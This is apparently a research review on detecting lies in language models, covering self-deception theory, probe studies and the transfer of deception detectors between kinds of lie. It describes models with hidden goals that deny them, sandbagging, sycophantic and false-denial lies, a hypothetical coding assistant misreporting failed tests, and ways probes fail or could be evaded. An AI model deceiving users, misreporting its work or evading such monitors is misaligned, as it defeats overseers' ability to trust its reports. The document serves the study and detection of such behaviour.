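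Researchers could test whether a probe merely recognises wrong answers by taking questions that a model gets wrong ten times out of ten and hinting at the right option. If the model follows the hint, its answer is correct, but the claim "I would have given the same answer without the hint" is still false. A probe that detects mismatches between stated and actual reasons should flag that claim.

A model that conceals a hint should also do so more often when admitting it would be embarrassing, whereas a model that can't tell what influenced its answer should omit harmless and embarrassing hints equally often. Young's results give some support to concealment. Models mentioned a professor's opinion in both their reasoning and their answer 58.8% of the time, but when the hint involved unauthorised or leaked information, 62.7% of responses mentioned it only in the reasoning. Embarrassment can't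 be the whole explanation, because the share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the reasoning was higher still (72.2%) for hints about the model's own previous answer. Professors are also a respectable source, so a model might cite one just because people do.

An auditor who suspects that a particular hint influenced an answer can delete the hint and ask the question again several times. This shows whether the hint mattered, regardless of what the model knows about itself. The test is harder to apply to the coding assistant, because the reward for finished jobs was in its training and the prompt has no line to delete.

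## Self-deception

If the coding assistant explains away its failed test persuasively enough, it may end up believing that the program works and report success sincerely. People seem to do much the same when they insist, against strong evidence, that their children are not taking drugs or that they themselves are not seriously ill. Some philosophers think such people still believe the truth at some level, in which case a detector might find that belief. Others think they never come to believe the truth.

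### Two paradoxes

Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, blames much of the confusion on the assumption that deceiving oneself works like deceiving someone else. Suppose Sam's wife is having an affair, and he deceives himself into believing that she is faithful ($p$). On that assumption, he must believe $\neg p$ as the deceiver and $p$ as the victim, which philosophers call the static paradox. The dynamic paradox concerns how he could manage to deceive himself, since a plan to fool someone rarely works if the victim knows about it, and Sam would know about his own plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a minority of philosophers doubt that self-deception is possible.

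Someone can hold contradictory beliefs, $\mathrm{Bel}(p)$ and $\mathrm{Bel}(\neg p)$, without $\mathrm{Bel}(p \land \neg p)$, by never putting the two together. But Sam seems to need to hold both beliefs in full awareness and use one to produce the other.

One way to deceive oneself is to spread the process over time. An official who has broken the law might destroy the records and forge diary entries, expecting to forget having done so. A year later the official reads the diary and sincerely believes it. An AI agent could do this without a poor memory. If it falsely writes "all tests pass" in a notes file and later starts afresh with only the notes, it will repeat the falsehood in good faith. A mismatch detector could catch the agent when it writes the note, but not when it later repeats the claim. Most self-deception seems to happen faster than this, though. An author can read accurate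 criticisms in a rejection letter and believe throughout that the article is excellent.

### Davidson's divided mind

In the 1980s, Donald Davidson accepted that self-deceivers hold two contradictory beliefs and proposed that a boundary in the mind keeps them apart. Some philosophers put a second agent behind the boundary, with its own desires and intentions, but Davidson's account doesn't require one. It does require the unwelcome belief to persist, because that belief explains the effort to deceive oneself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* notes that defenders of the two-belief model generally think that recognising the truth motivates a person to believe the opposite.

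Amen's *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* defends Davidson's theory of a divided mind against two objections from John Heil. Heil argues that the theory becomes implausible once the metaphor of division is spelled out, and that other models explain irrationality without dividing the mind. Mele objects that Davidson asks too much of self-deceivers. Evidence of an affair can feel threatening to Sam, and so bias how he thinks about it, before he has judged that it outweighs the evidence against one.

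Even philosophers who think self-deception is intentional tend to agree that nobody should assume the mind is divided just to explain it. This objection is weaker for language models because their apparent beliefs can change with the prompt, as when Gemini seemed to believe it was Qwen.

If Davidson is right, Sam still holds the contrary belief, and a truth probe might detect it by giving "Sally is faithful" a low score while he asserts it. A follow-up probe might do worse, because the part of Sam's mind that believes the statement would answer the question "did you lie?" Some philosophers instead hold that self-deceivers believe only the unwelcome truth, but mistakenly believe that they believe the welcome falsehood. In that case, a truth probe should detect Sam's disbelief, but a follow-up probe might miss it because he could sincerely answer that he had said what he believed.

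### Looking for the second belief in people

Psychologists have tried to detect the hidden belief directly. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackheim played people recordings of voices and measured bodily reactions such as changes in skin conductance. Some people said that their own voice was not theirs, while their skin reacted as it usually does when people recognise themselves. Gur and Sackheim concluded that these people held two contradictory beliefs and were unaware of one of them. Their method compared what people said with how their skin reacted, much as a mismatch detector compares a model's statements with its activations.

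Mele doubts that the skin reactions were evidence of a belief. The body might react to a familiar sound at a lower threshold than the mind needs to form a belief about it. Another team found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so the reactions may have shown only that a voice was familiar. The same doubt applies to probes, which may detect a retained copy of the log rather than a belief.

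In a study by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, people held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear. The researchers then told some that tolerating more pain was a sign of a healthy heart, and others that tolerating less was. On a second attempt, people tended to shift their tolerance in the favourable direction, but most denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky inferred that many of them also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele replies that the wish for a healthy heart could have changed their behaviour without their believing, at any level, that it had. If he is right, even a perfect reading of their beliefs would reveal nothing that contradicted their denials.

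### Mele's account without a second belief

Mele thinks that people ordinarily deceive themselves without planning to and without holding a belief contrary to the one they want to hold. A wish can make welcome evidence more vivid, draw attention away from other evidence, or change how someone interprets it. In his example, a friend tells Sam that Sally has been to the theatre with a Mr Jones. Sam reasons that a woman having an affair would hide it, so her going out in public shows that she isn't having one. He can deceive himself this way without first concluding that she is unfaithful.

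Mele's evidence includes an experiment by Kunda in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women by causing a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, the heavy consumers were slightly more convinced. When the article described a milder danger, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. The threatened women may have looked harder for flaws or read less carefully, and they could have done either without first believing the article.

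Mele proposes that someone deceives themselves in acquiring a belief that $p$ if four conditions hold:

1. $p$ is false.
2. The person treats evidence about $p$ in a way that some motive biases.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal way and not through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence the person has supports $\neg p$ more than $p$.

These conditions are enough for self-deception, but Mele does not think every case must meet all of them. For example, someone might gather evidence so selectively that the evidence they have favours the falsehood.

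Critics say that this leaves out the tension in many cases. Ellen, for example, says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results and ignores an email from her teacher about her performance. She seems to know that she is failing. Mele answers that merely suspecting it would explain her behaviour just as well. Richard Holton argues that someone who freely admits to ignoring unwelcome evidence is wilfully ignorant, not self-deceived, so self-deceivers must also be wrong about themselves. To cover this, Mele later offered the further condition that the person wrongly regards their own reasoning as properly directed.

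On Mele's account, a self-deceived speaker believes what they say, so a detector that looks for a mismatch between belief and output would find none. But he allows that the speaker may suspect the truth, and that suspicion might be detectable. He treats "believes that $p$" as shorthand for believing it to a degree above 0.5. Suppose one assistant has a clean log and is 97% sure that its program works, while another has explained away a failure and is 70% sure. A detector that flags only statements the model considers more likely false than true would flag neither. But it would give the second report a more suspicious score, and over many such pairs its AUROC could be high even though none of the reports was a lie. An auditor could use the higher score as a sign of overconfidence, but not as evidence of a lie.

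Otherwise, the only thing to look for is the biased process that led to the belief. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes, which detected a hint's influence before a model began reasoning, are closer to what is needed than any truth probe.

### Trivers and the advantage of sincerity

The biologist Robert Trivers claimed that self-deception evolved because it makes people better at deceiving others. In a passage that Mele quotes, Trivers lists "shifty eyes, sweaty palms, and croaky voices" as signs that can give a conscious liar away, and someone who isn't aware of the deception won't show them.

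Trivers adopted Gur and Sackheim's definition, in which the self-deceived person still holds the true belief unconsciously. Mele points out that this is hard to reconcile with the rest of Trivers's theory. If an unconscious belief makes the skin react, it could produce the signs that self-deception is supposed to hide. Natural selection for convincing deceivers should therefore favour people who don't hold the true belief at all. Self-deception may also be an accidental by-product of our evolutionary history, a possibility listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

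Trivers's argument is the most worrying of the three for lie detection, because pressure to be convincing would favour the form that a comparison between belief and output can't catch. But it isn't clear that language models face this pressure. People evolved among others who could see their faces and hear their voices, whereas a model's users see only its text. A model that lies fluently gains little by losing the true belief, and it may perform worse, since an assistant that believes its program works won't fix the bug. The pressure would be much greater if developers used a lie detector during training and rewarded models for passing it. A model could then earn the reward by being honest, by keeping its disbelief where the detector can't read it, or by believing what it says.

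### What would count as self-deception in a model

A familiar difficulty with Mele's conditions is that nobody can check them. In Sam's case, no one can observe what he would have believed about his marriage if he didn't care. *Real ascriptions of self-deception are fallible moral judgments* (1997), a commentary on Mele's article, objects that the conditions make it impossible in practice to say definitely that someone is self-deceived, so people who say it are making large inferences and may often be wrong.

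Researchers could test a model for self-deception by showing it the same log of a failed test twice, once as its own work, with a reward that depends on success, and once as another model's work, with nothing at stake. If it treats the failure as real in the second case but as a fluke in the first, the stake has biased how it reads the evidence. They could then remove the stake and ask again. If the model now admits that the failure was real, it was probably lying or playing along before, but if it still calls the failure a fluke, its belief may have changed. A truth probe might then help to separate Davidson's version of self-deception, in which the probe would find that the model disbelieves its own claim, from Mele's, in which it would not.

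A model's answer to a repeated question is hard to interpret. If its earlier reasoning is still in the context, the model may repeat its conclusion merely to be consistent. If the researchers delete that reasoning, they may also delete the belief, because a belief formed during a conversation may exist nowhere else. A self-deceptive belief that outlasts the conversation would have to be in the model's weights or in notes that it reads later.

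Two studies from 2026 come near these questions. Neither was designed to test for self-deception, and their evidence is only suggestive.

### One model, two characters

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model that somewhat resembles a divided mind. It promotes Bird Labs, the fictional cloud company, only when a line in its system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, and it behaves like the original model when the line marks the user as a free customer. They trained it to imitate a copy that was instructed to promote the company to enterprise customers and deny having that goal, but was given no such instructions with free customers.

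| Test | Enterprise | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs when asked about renting or choosing AI chips | 158 of 159 | 0 of 159 |
| Reveals the goal when given a password | 99 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Denies the goal when questioned | 92 of 92 | 90 of 90 |
| Share of denials the probe flags | 94% | 2% |
| Probe's AUROC against honest denials of other goals | 0.997 | 0.745 |

The probe flagged about 2% of honest answers to enterprise customers, and it flagged the free-tier denials no more often than that. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier *persona*, the character the model plays in that context, in some sense "believes" that it has no hidden goal.

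A follower of Davidson might say that the free-tier character also has a contrary belief behind a boundary. The AUROC of 0.745 gives this some support, since denials of the Bird Labs goal scored higher than honest denials about three times in four. In the one free-tier answer where the model gave in to the password, it also recited the Bird Labs instructions, so the information is not completely inaccessible. But in Davidson's theory the hidden belief has effects, and the goal had no visible effect on the model's recommendations to free customers. The higher scores could also come from the subject of the questions. Researchers could check this with the control from *The Geometry of Lies*, by having the original model read the same transcripts.

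A simpler reading is that the free-tier character is honest. A penalty during training kept its behaviour close to the original model's, which has no hidden goal and, when asked, answers that it has none. If "do you have a hidden goal?" refers to the character in this conversation, the denial is true.

If the question covers the model in every context, the denial is false, but the model may not know that. The organism that does badly on English maths may be a similar case, since the probe was much better at detecting its denials after the organism had seen an example of its own behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the same test on the Bird Labs organism, but only with the enterprise prompt. It would be more informative to show the free-tier character a conversation in which it promoted Bird Labs, or to ask it what it would recommend to an enterprise customer. If it correctly predicted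 that it would push Bird Labs and still denied having any hidden goal, ignorance would no longer be a good explanation for the denial.

The honest second character fits the results best, whether or not it has the gap in self-knowledge. The probe can't settle whether it does, because it should not fire on either a true denial or a sincere mistake. Neither would be self-deception on Mele's account, because the free-tier character had no evidence about its behaviour with enterprise customers to misread and no apparent motive for misreading it.

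Even with an excellent probe, an auditor who questioned this model as a free customer would probably clear it by mistake. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that if a model causes damage only while a malicious persona is active, probing it at other times may reveal nothing.

### Models that disown their deceptive answers

People who deceive themselves may view their own conduct too favorably. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, ran a test that could reveal something similar in models. They showed a model two of its own answers to the same question, without saying where they came from. A monitor had classified one as deceptive and the other as not. They asked the model to ignore ethics and safety and pick the answer it would be more likely to produce.

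| Questions | Qwen3-32B picks the deceptive answer | GPT-OSS-20B picks the deceptive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical dilemmas | 9% | 5% |
| Conflicting motives and pressures | 31–32% | 0–1% |
| Known facts | 14% | 2% |
| Disinformation | 56% | 3% |

The models mostly disowned the deceptive answers, except for Qwen on disinformation. They could usually recognize the deception. When shown a deceptive answer alone, with a definition of deception, Qwen called it deceptive 92% of the time and GPT-OSS 97%.

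A model that condemns a deceptive answer and says it would answer honestly may not be deceiving itself. The deceptive answers came from prompts that told the model to give a false answer, and the other answers came from prompts that didn't. The question about which answer it would produce contained no such instruction, so the model was predicting its behaviour under different conditions. Its prediction was probably accurate, since on the ethical dilemmas the monitor found almost no deception unless the prompt had asked for a falsehood.

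Disowning is even less surprising given how Asad and colleagues chose the pairs. They kept a pair only if the model's answer without the instruction to lie had passed the monitor, so the model had answered every question in the test honestly at least once. The answers also included the model's reasoning, which may have mentioned the instruction. A model reading that reasoning could reasonably conclude that it had given the answer because someone told it to.

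Another result counts against the idea that the model is protecting a flattering self-image. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 ethical dilemmas paired with the unethical answer. After training, the rate at which it picked the deceptive answer rose from 9% to 48% on new dilemmas and from 31% to 74% on questions about conflicting motives. It recognised deceptive answers at least as well as before. A model protecting its self-image should have kept denying that it would give such answers.

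The models also usually said that the deception would have been apparent when they wrote the answer (90% of the time for Qwen and 77% for GPT-OSS, among answers they called deceptive). They made this judgement afterwards, and their activations don't confirm it. Asad and colleagues trained a linear probe that detected a model's recognition of deception while the model was judging an answer, with AUROCs of 0.92–0.96. On activations from the writing of the answers, the probe did no better than random directions, so they don't claim that the models recognised the deception as they wrote.

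A fairer test would use deceptive answers that nobody had asked for, remove the reasoning, and compare how often each model predicts it will give such answers with how often it does. If a model deceived users in half of its attempts but predicted that it almost never would, its prediction would be wrong. Another experiment would be needed to show that the model made this error because the mistaken view was flattering.

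### Whether training changes what a model believes

The training on unethical answers also bears on whether models come to believe what training rewards them for saying. Asad and colleagues had models rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each of their answers was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. On two benchmarks not used in the training, Qwen's average rating for how firmly it could defend its answers rose by about 0.10 under a neutral prompt, while its average rating for their correctness changed by at most 0.002. Becoming readier to defend answers without reporting more belief in them is closer to advocacy than to self-deception. But the training gave Qwen no incentive to believe any particular falsehood on those benchmarks, so this is not a direct test of whether incentives change beliefs.

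Other researchers had trained models to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Reported belief was very different in these models. With the trigger present, a Gemma model gave its false answers an average probability of 0.84 of being correct, and a Qwen model gave its false answers 0.87. Asad and colleagues say that these models behave as though they believe the falsehoods. For the Qwen model, neither the ratings nor the probabilities of the words it wrote distinguished false answers from true ones much better than chance.

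Even if these models did believe their false answers, training had taught them the answers directly, without evidence to misread, which is more like indoctrination than self-deception. The models also may not have believed the answers. Each model rated its answer in the same response, with the trigger still in the prompt, so the trigger could have affected both the answer and the rating. Without a trigger, the models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, so they had not lost the information. If a truth probe still classified the triggered answers as false, that would suggest that the correct belief had survived, as in Davidson's divided mind. If the probe agreed with the model's ratings, a mismatch detector would detect nothing.

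## Whether the different kinds share one internal signal

Researchers can produce thousands of instructed lies, but they have few trustworthy examples of the dishonesty that worries them most. This would matter less if every kind of dishonesty left the same internal trace, because a detector trained on instructed lies would then also catch hidden goals and sandbagging. Researchers usually look for a common trace with a transfer test, in which they train a detector on one kind of dishonesty and try it on another.

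### What a transfer test can show

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, and lying shifts them by an amount that depends on the kind of lie. A simple probe uses the average shift in its training data as its weights. A positive number in the last two columns below means the probe correctly gives lies higher scores than honest answers.

| | Shift from instructed lies | Shift from sandbagging lies | Trained on instructed lies, tested on sandbagging | Trained on both, tested on either |
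|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signal | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| No shared signal | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |

In the top row, both kinds of lie raise the first number, but a probe trained on instructed lies relies mostly on the second number and ranks sandbagging lies below honest answers. A failed transfer therefore doesn't rule out a shared signal, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. In the bottom row, a probe trained on both kinds detects both even though they have nothing in common, so its success doesn't show that they share a signal. Training on several kinds and testing on one left out of the training data is more informative, because the probe should miss that kind if it shares no signal with the others.

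### A probe for each kind of deception

The Apollo probe was trained on one pair of instructions, which told the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a dishonest one. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 variants of the probe on Gemma-2-9B and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC came from each choice they made. They then repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.

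| What the researchers varied | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the honest and deceptive instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts in the training sentences | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens the probe reads | 0.6% | 0.3% |

They conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. The percentages only weakly support this, because they depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. The training sentences were all statements of fact, while the instructions could differ in role, tone and type of deception. A probe can also recognise an instruction without detecting any intention, as Jayabahu's probes did when the replies contained nothing false.

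Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instructions for 16 specific types of deception, including bluffing, concealment, evasion and white lies. Across ten test sets, the original probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe they could select in advance reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each test set raised the average to 0.797.

Some of that last gain is luck, because the researchers chose the best probe for each test set after seeing the results. To find out how much, they split each test set in half and picked the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The differences between probes are therefore real, but choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the deception that an auditor hopes to catch.

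It would be more useful to choose a probe by the type of dishonesty it is named for. When Natarajan and colleagues wrote new scenarios for each of the 16 types, the matching probe beat the original probe on 12 types but was among the top three on only eight. Many probes did well on the same scenarios, and six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had highly correlated scores. The researchers accept that their specialised probes may partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against a single all-purpose probe than against a common signal.

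The original probe did worst on lies models told under pressure from a role, with an AUROC of 0.374. In one example, a Boeing spokesperson has to say whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would have lied. A probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies got this case right. Von Klinski and colleagues similarly found that their probes scored obedience as honesty.

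### Fabrication, omission and exaggeration

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared training data containing different types of lie. They took the lies from DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive replies. Cundy and Gleave (2025) created DolusChat for *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, which found that training a model against a lie detector can make the model honest or teach it to evade the detector.

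Moustafa and colleagues trained linear probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, and trained another probe without DolusChat. They tested the probes on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, using activations from one-fifth and two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.

| Lie in the test | Best training data, earlier layer | Best training data, later layer |
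|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | Exaggeration | Fabrication |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | No DolusChat | No DolusChat |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | Fabrication | Omission |
| Denying that it knows hazardous answers | Omission | Omission |

No type of lie was consistently the best to train on, and training on the mixture never worked best. Some of these differences may be noise, because the researchers sampled only 1,000 DolusChat examples and did not test for statistical significance.

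The omissions may also differ from the assistant's list of 41 passing tests, because Cundy and Gleave call a reply deceptive only if something earlier in the conversation directly contradicts it. A reply that left out a fact but contained no false statement would not meet that definition, so good transfer from these omissions would not show that a lie detector can catch pure omission.

The most surprising result came from false denials of hazardous knowledge. In these cases, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it does know. Nearly all the probes had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.16, so they scored an honest answer above a lie about 85% of the time. The signal was inverted, not missing. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on half of this test set and tested it on the other half, the AUROC was 0.94–0.95. (That probe had the further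 advantage of reading activations after a follow-up question.)

They infer that a model's internal representation of a fabrication is the reverse of its representation of a false denial. But the wording of the replies could produce the same result. According to *The Geometry of Lies*, 125 of Llama-3.3-70B's 139 lies on this test were denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. A detector that flagged every denial, true or false, would have an AUROC of

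$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{125}{139} - \tfrac{135}{2000}\right) \approx 0.916.$$

A detector that scored every denial as honest would have an AUROC of 0.084. A probe could therefore tend to rate lies as more honest than honest answers just by associating lies with confident claims and honesty with "I don't know". This is another case of the aliasing problem, except that the probe confuses honesty with modest wording instead of with truth.

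The inversion also depends on the layer. On these lies, an Apollo-style probe on Llama had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Even at layer 40, the probe would have been useless as an alarm, because it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

### Separating knowledge from persona

*The Geometry of Lies* tries to improve transfer by separately measuring whether the model is playing a deceptive character and whether it knows the answer.

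To compute the *persona direction*, the researchers had models play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and an expert pretending to be a novice, and honest ones, such as a fact checker and a real novice. They then subtracted the average activations for the honest characters from those for the deceptive ones.

For the *knowledge direction*, they used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places. They wrote the same denials after both sets, for example "I do not know the answer.", and calculated

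$$d_{\text{knowledge}} = \bar{h}_{\text{known}} - \bar{h}_{\text{unknowable}},$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is an average of the activations over the denial. The denial is false after a known question and true after an unknowable one. Since the words are the same, they can't account for the difference.

The researchers then looked only at test cases where lies and honest denials used the same sentence (or, for Gemma, the same opening sentence). They compared each direction's AUROC with those of 1,000 random directions. The last column gives the score that only 2.5% of the random directions exceeded.

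| Model | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The persona direction did little or no better than the random limit when the words were held constant. A version built only from the characters who denied or admitted knowledge had looked excellent on the full test, but on Llama it flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, which means it was detecting denials. The knowledge direction did better on Llama and Mistral, but it only slightly beat the random limit on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where the test contained just 34 lies.

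This supports the idea that wording caused much of the trouble with false denials, but it is weaker evidence that a knowledge direction solves the problem. On Llama, the Apollo-style probe from the same layer scored 0.779 on the same cases, which is not reliably different from 0.793. The lies and honest denials also answered different questions, so either method might have been responding to the questions.

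If confusing persona with knowledge explained most transfer failures, a detector that measured both should transfer well everywhere. On Llama, the combined detector averaged an AUROC of 0.922 on new datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset, but the persona direction alone reached 0.916. On Qwen, the combined detector scored 0.514, below the single-dataset probes at 0.559. Having Qwen play its characters more convincingly did not fix this, and the researchers don't know why the detector fails on Qwen.

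### Training on half the kinds

Hopkins and colleagues, working with Anthropic, ran a larger test of transfer to kinds of lie absent from the training data. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including factual lies under pressure, sandbagging, sycophancy, role-play and false explanations of a model's own reasoning.

Instead of training a probe, researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to read a conversation and answer "Did you lie?". In principle, this lets the detector use any signal in the model, including one too complicated for a probe at a single layer. Fine-tuning on half the kinds of lie raised the AUROC on those kinds from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, the AUROC never rose above 0.70–0.75, which was barely better than asking the original model.

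Detectors trained on other kinds of lie could hardly detect sandbagging. But a detector trained on models falsely denying that they could work with ASCII characters did well on chess sandbagging, where models also claimed to be less able than they were. One trained on some forms of sycophancy did reasonably well on others. Detectors transferred better between conversations that looked more alike, which supports the researchers' suspicion that the detectors had learned to recognise agreement or claims of inability.

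Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. A model may be confabulating when it explains an answer. Some of the behaviour may be reflexive. The context may also have changed what the model believes, so a model playing a company's press officer might sincerely hold the company's view of a product recall. In each case, the researchers would have labelled as a lie something that isn't one, or at least isn't the same sort of lie as the rest.

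The labels look unreliable. When GPT-5 rechecked them with full information about each case, about 25% changed. For self-sycophancy, where a model defends its own earlier statements against the evidence, 46% changed. Wrong labels could give a good detector a low score, because recognizing a sincere answer as honest would count as an error if the answer had been mislabeled as dishonest.

Problems with the labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, had AUROCs of 0.98–0.99 without fine-tuning, which would be hard to achieve if the final labels were mostly arbitrary. These scores don't show that lies share an internal signal, because a capable model can detect many lies from the text.

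### How far text alone can go

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest held in July, tested how much access to a model's internals helps in detecting lies. Nine independent teams produced datasets of lies. The contest ranked detectors by their average AUROC across held-out datasets, so a detector that caught only one kind of lie would do badly. In one track, detectors could read conversations, question the suspect model and use a small trusted model. In the other, they could also read the suspect model's activations and the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

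EleutherAI, a research group that led both tracks of the contest for most of the month, describes its methods in a post. Its text-only method had the small trusted model answer the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply, rewrite that reply as a list of plain claims, and judge whether the reply was deceptive. This method had an average AUROC of 0.926 on the contest's validation data, and EleutherAI's best method with access to internals reached 0.945.

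Activations contributed little even to that small improvement. EleutherAI kept the text-only judge and added the suspect model's own assessment of its transcript, measured from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". EleutherAI used a linear probe only when a conversation involved tools and the judge found no claims to check.

The validation data probably favoured the judge. Many of the contest's practice lies were plain factual errors, such as the claim that Somalia is a type of pasta. The organisers' simple judge had an AUROC of 0.961 on one of the two validation sets, though it was close to chance on the other. The final test was harder. The best entry in the track with internal access averaged 0.868 on eight of the test's ten datasets, according to *The Geometry of Lies*. The detector combining knowledge and persona would have averaged 0.657 and come 16th out of 30, behind an Apollo-style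 probe at 0.784.

EleutherAI also found that a judge can identify some lies even when the suspect words them exactly like honest answers. It took 60 trivia questions that Gemma-3-27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and followed each with "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three judges distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. A judge's own ability to answer the question separated them better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from much of the same text, so they tend to be able to answer the same questions.

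This complicates the evidence for a common signal. A detector can do well on several kinds of lie by using factual knowledge, without detecting anything that happens inside a model when it lies. To rule this out for a probe, researchers can test the probe on lies about hidden goals or have another model read the same transcripts.

After the contest, EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wider collection of lies. Each probe was very good on some datasets, but on at least one it was inverted, meaning it tended to score lies as more honest than truthful answers. EleutherAI thinks the probes detect real signals whose relation to lying changes with the context. In the top row of the earlier table, for example, the second number rises with one kind of lie and falls with the other.

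### More varied training data

The best evidence for a shared signal comes from probes trained on many kinds of lie. Probes trained on one of the Llama datasets in *The Geometry of Lies* had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others. When the researchers trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth, the average rose to 0.850. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well.

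Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 28 families of transcripts. The probes also worked on most of the hidden goals and on political censorship, neither of which was in the training data. The bottom row of the table can't explain this success on new kinds of lie, because if each kind had a completely separate signal, training on some would not help with the rest.

Several other attempts to add data failed:

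- Hopkins and colleagues combined more datasets without improving transfer. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples.
- Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on the more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues. Its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies went from 84% to 81%.
- *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* found that more examples of instructed lies could make transfer worse, perhaps because they fitted the probe more closely to the instruction to lie.

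These results are compatible if new data helps only when it removes shortcuts. With more examples of instructed lies, the instruction still predicts the lie. Adding sycophancy and sandbagging may only give the detector two more shortcuts to learn. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead used the same kinds of follow-up reply after lies and honest answers, so the detector couldn't use wording as a shortcut. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by varying the number of kinds of dishonesty and the shortcuts separately. The studies also used different detectors and models.

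Ying and colleagues tested this overlap more directly by training linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five sorts: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, and on most tests where the model lied to achieve a goal. But the probes were close to chance on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

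The probes did as badly on a test in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. That failure is partly a matter of definition. Ying and colleagues count a *true* statement as the lie in this test because the user expects a false one, so a probe that tracked truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.

A single probe trained on all the domains did well on every one. After removing the general directions from the activations, the researchers could also find others that worked in only one domain. They conclude that the activations contain directions of every degree of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work for a single kind of statement.

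The general direction may not be a signal that the model uses. When the researchers altered a smaller Llama model's activations using each direction, most of the specific directions made the model slightly more confident in correct answers, while the general one made it slightly less confident. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a combination of specific ones, as in the bottom row of the table. Such a direction would still help detect the kinds of lie in its training data, but there would be no reason to expect it to detect a new kind.

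They also found that the similarity between two probes predicts how well one will do on the other's data, provided that the measure gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations, the similarity between probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

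This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In *The Geometry of Lies*, the figures were 67% and 41%. However, an auditor can't use the measure for an unfamiliar kind of lie, because calculating $w_B$ requires labelled examples of that kind.

The overlap also changes with further training. In the version of Llama-70B trained only to predict text, probes trained on four of the five sorts of statement (all but ethics) detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the version trained further as a chat assistant, the figure was 0.62. It also fell in the smaller Llama models and in Qwen models. A detector that transfers to sycophancy on one version of a model may therefore need retesting after each round of training.
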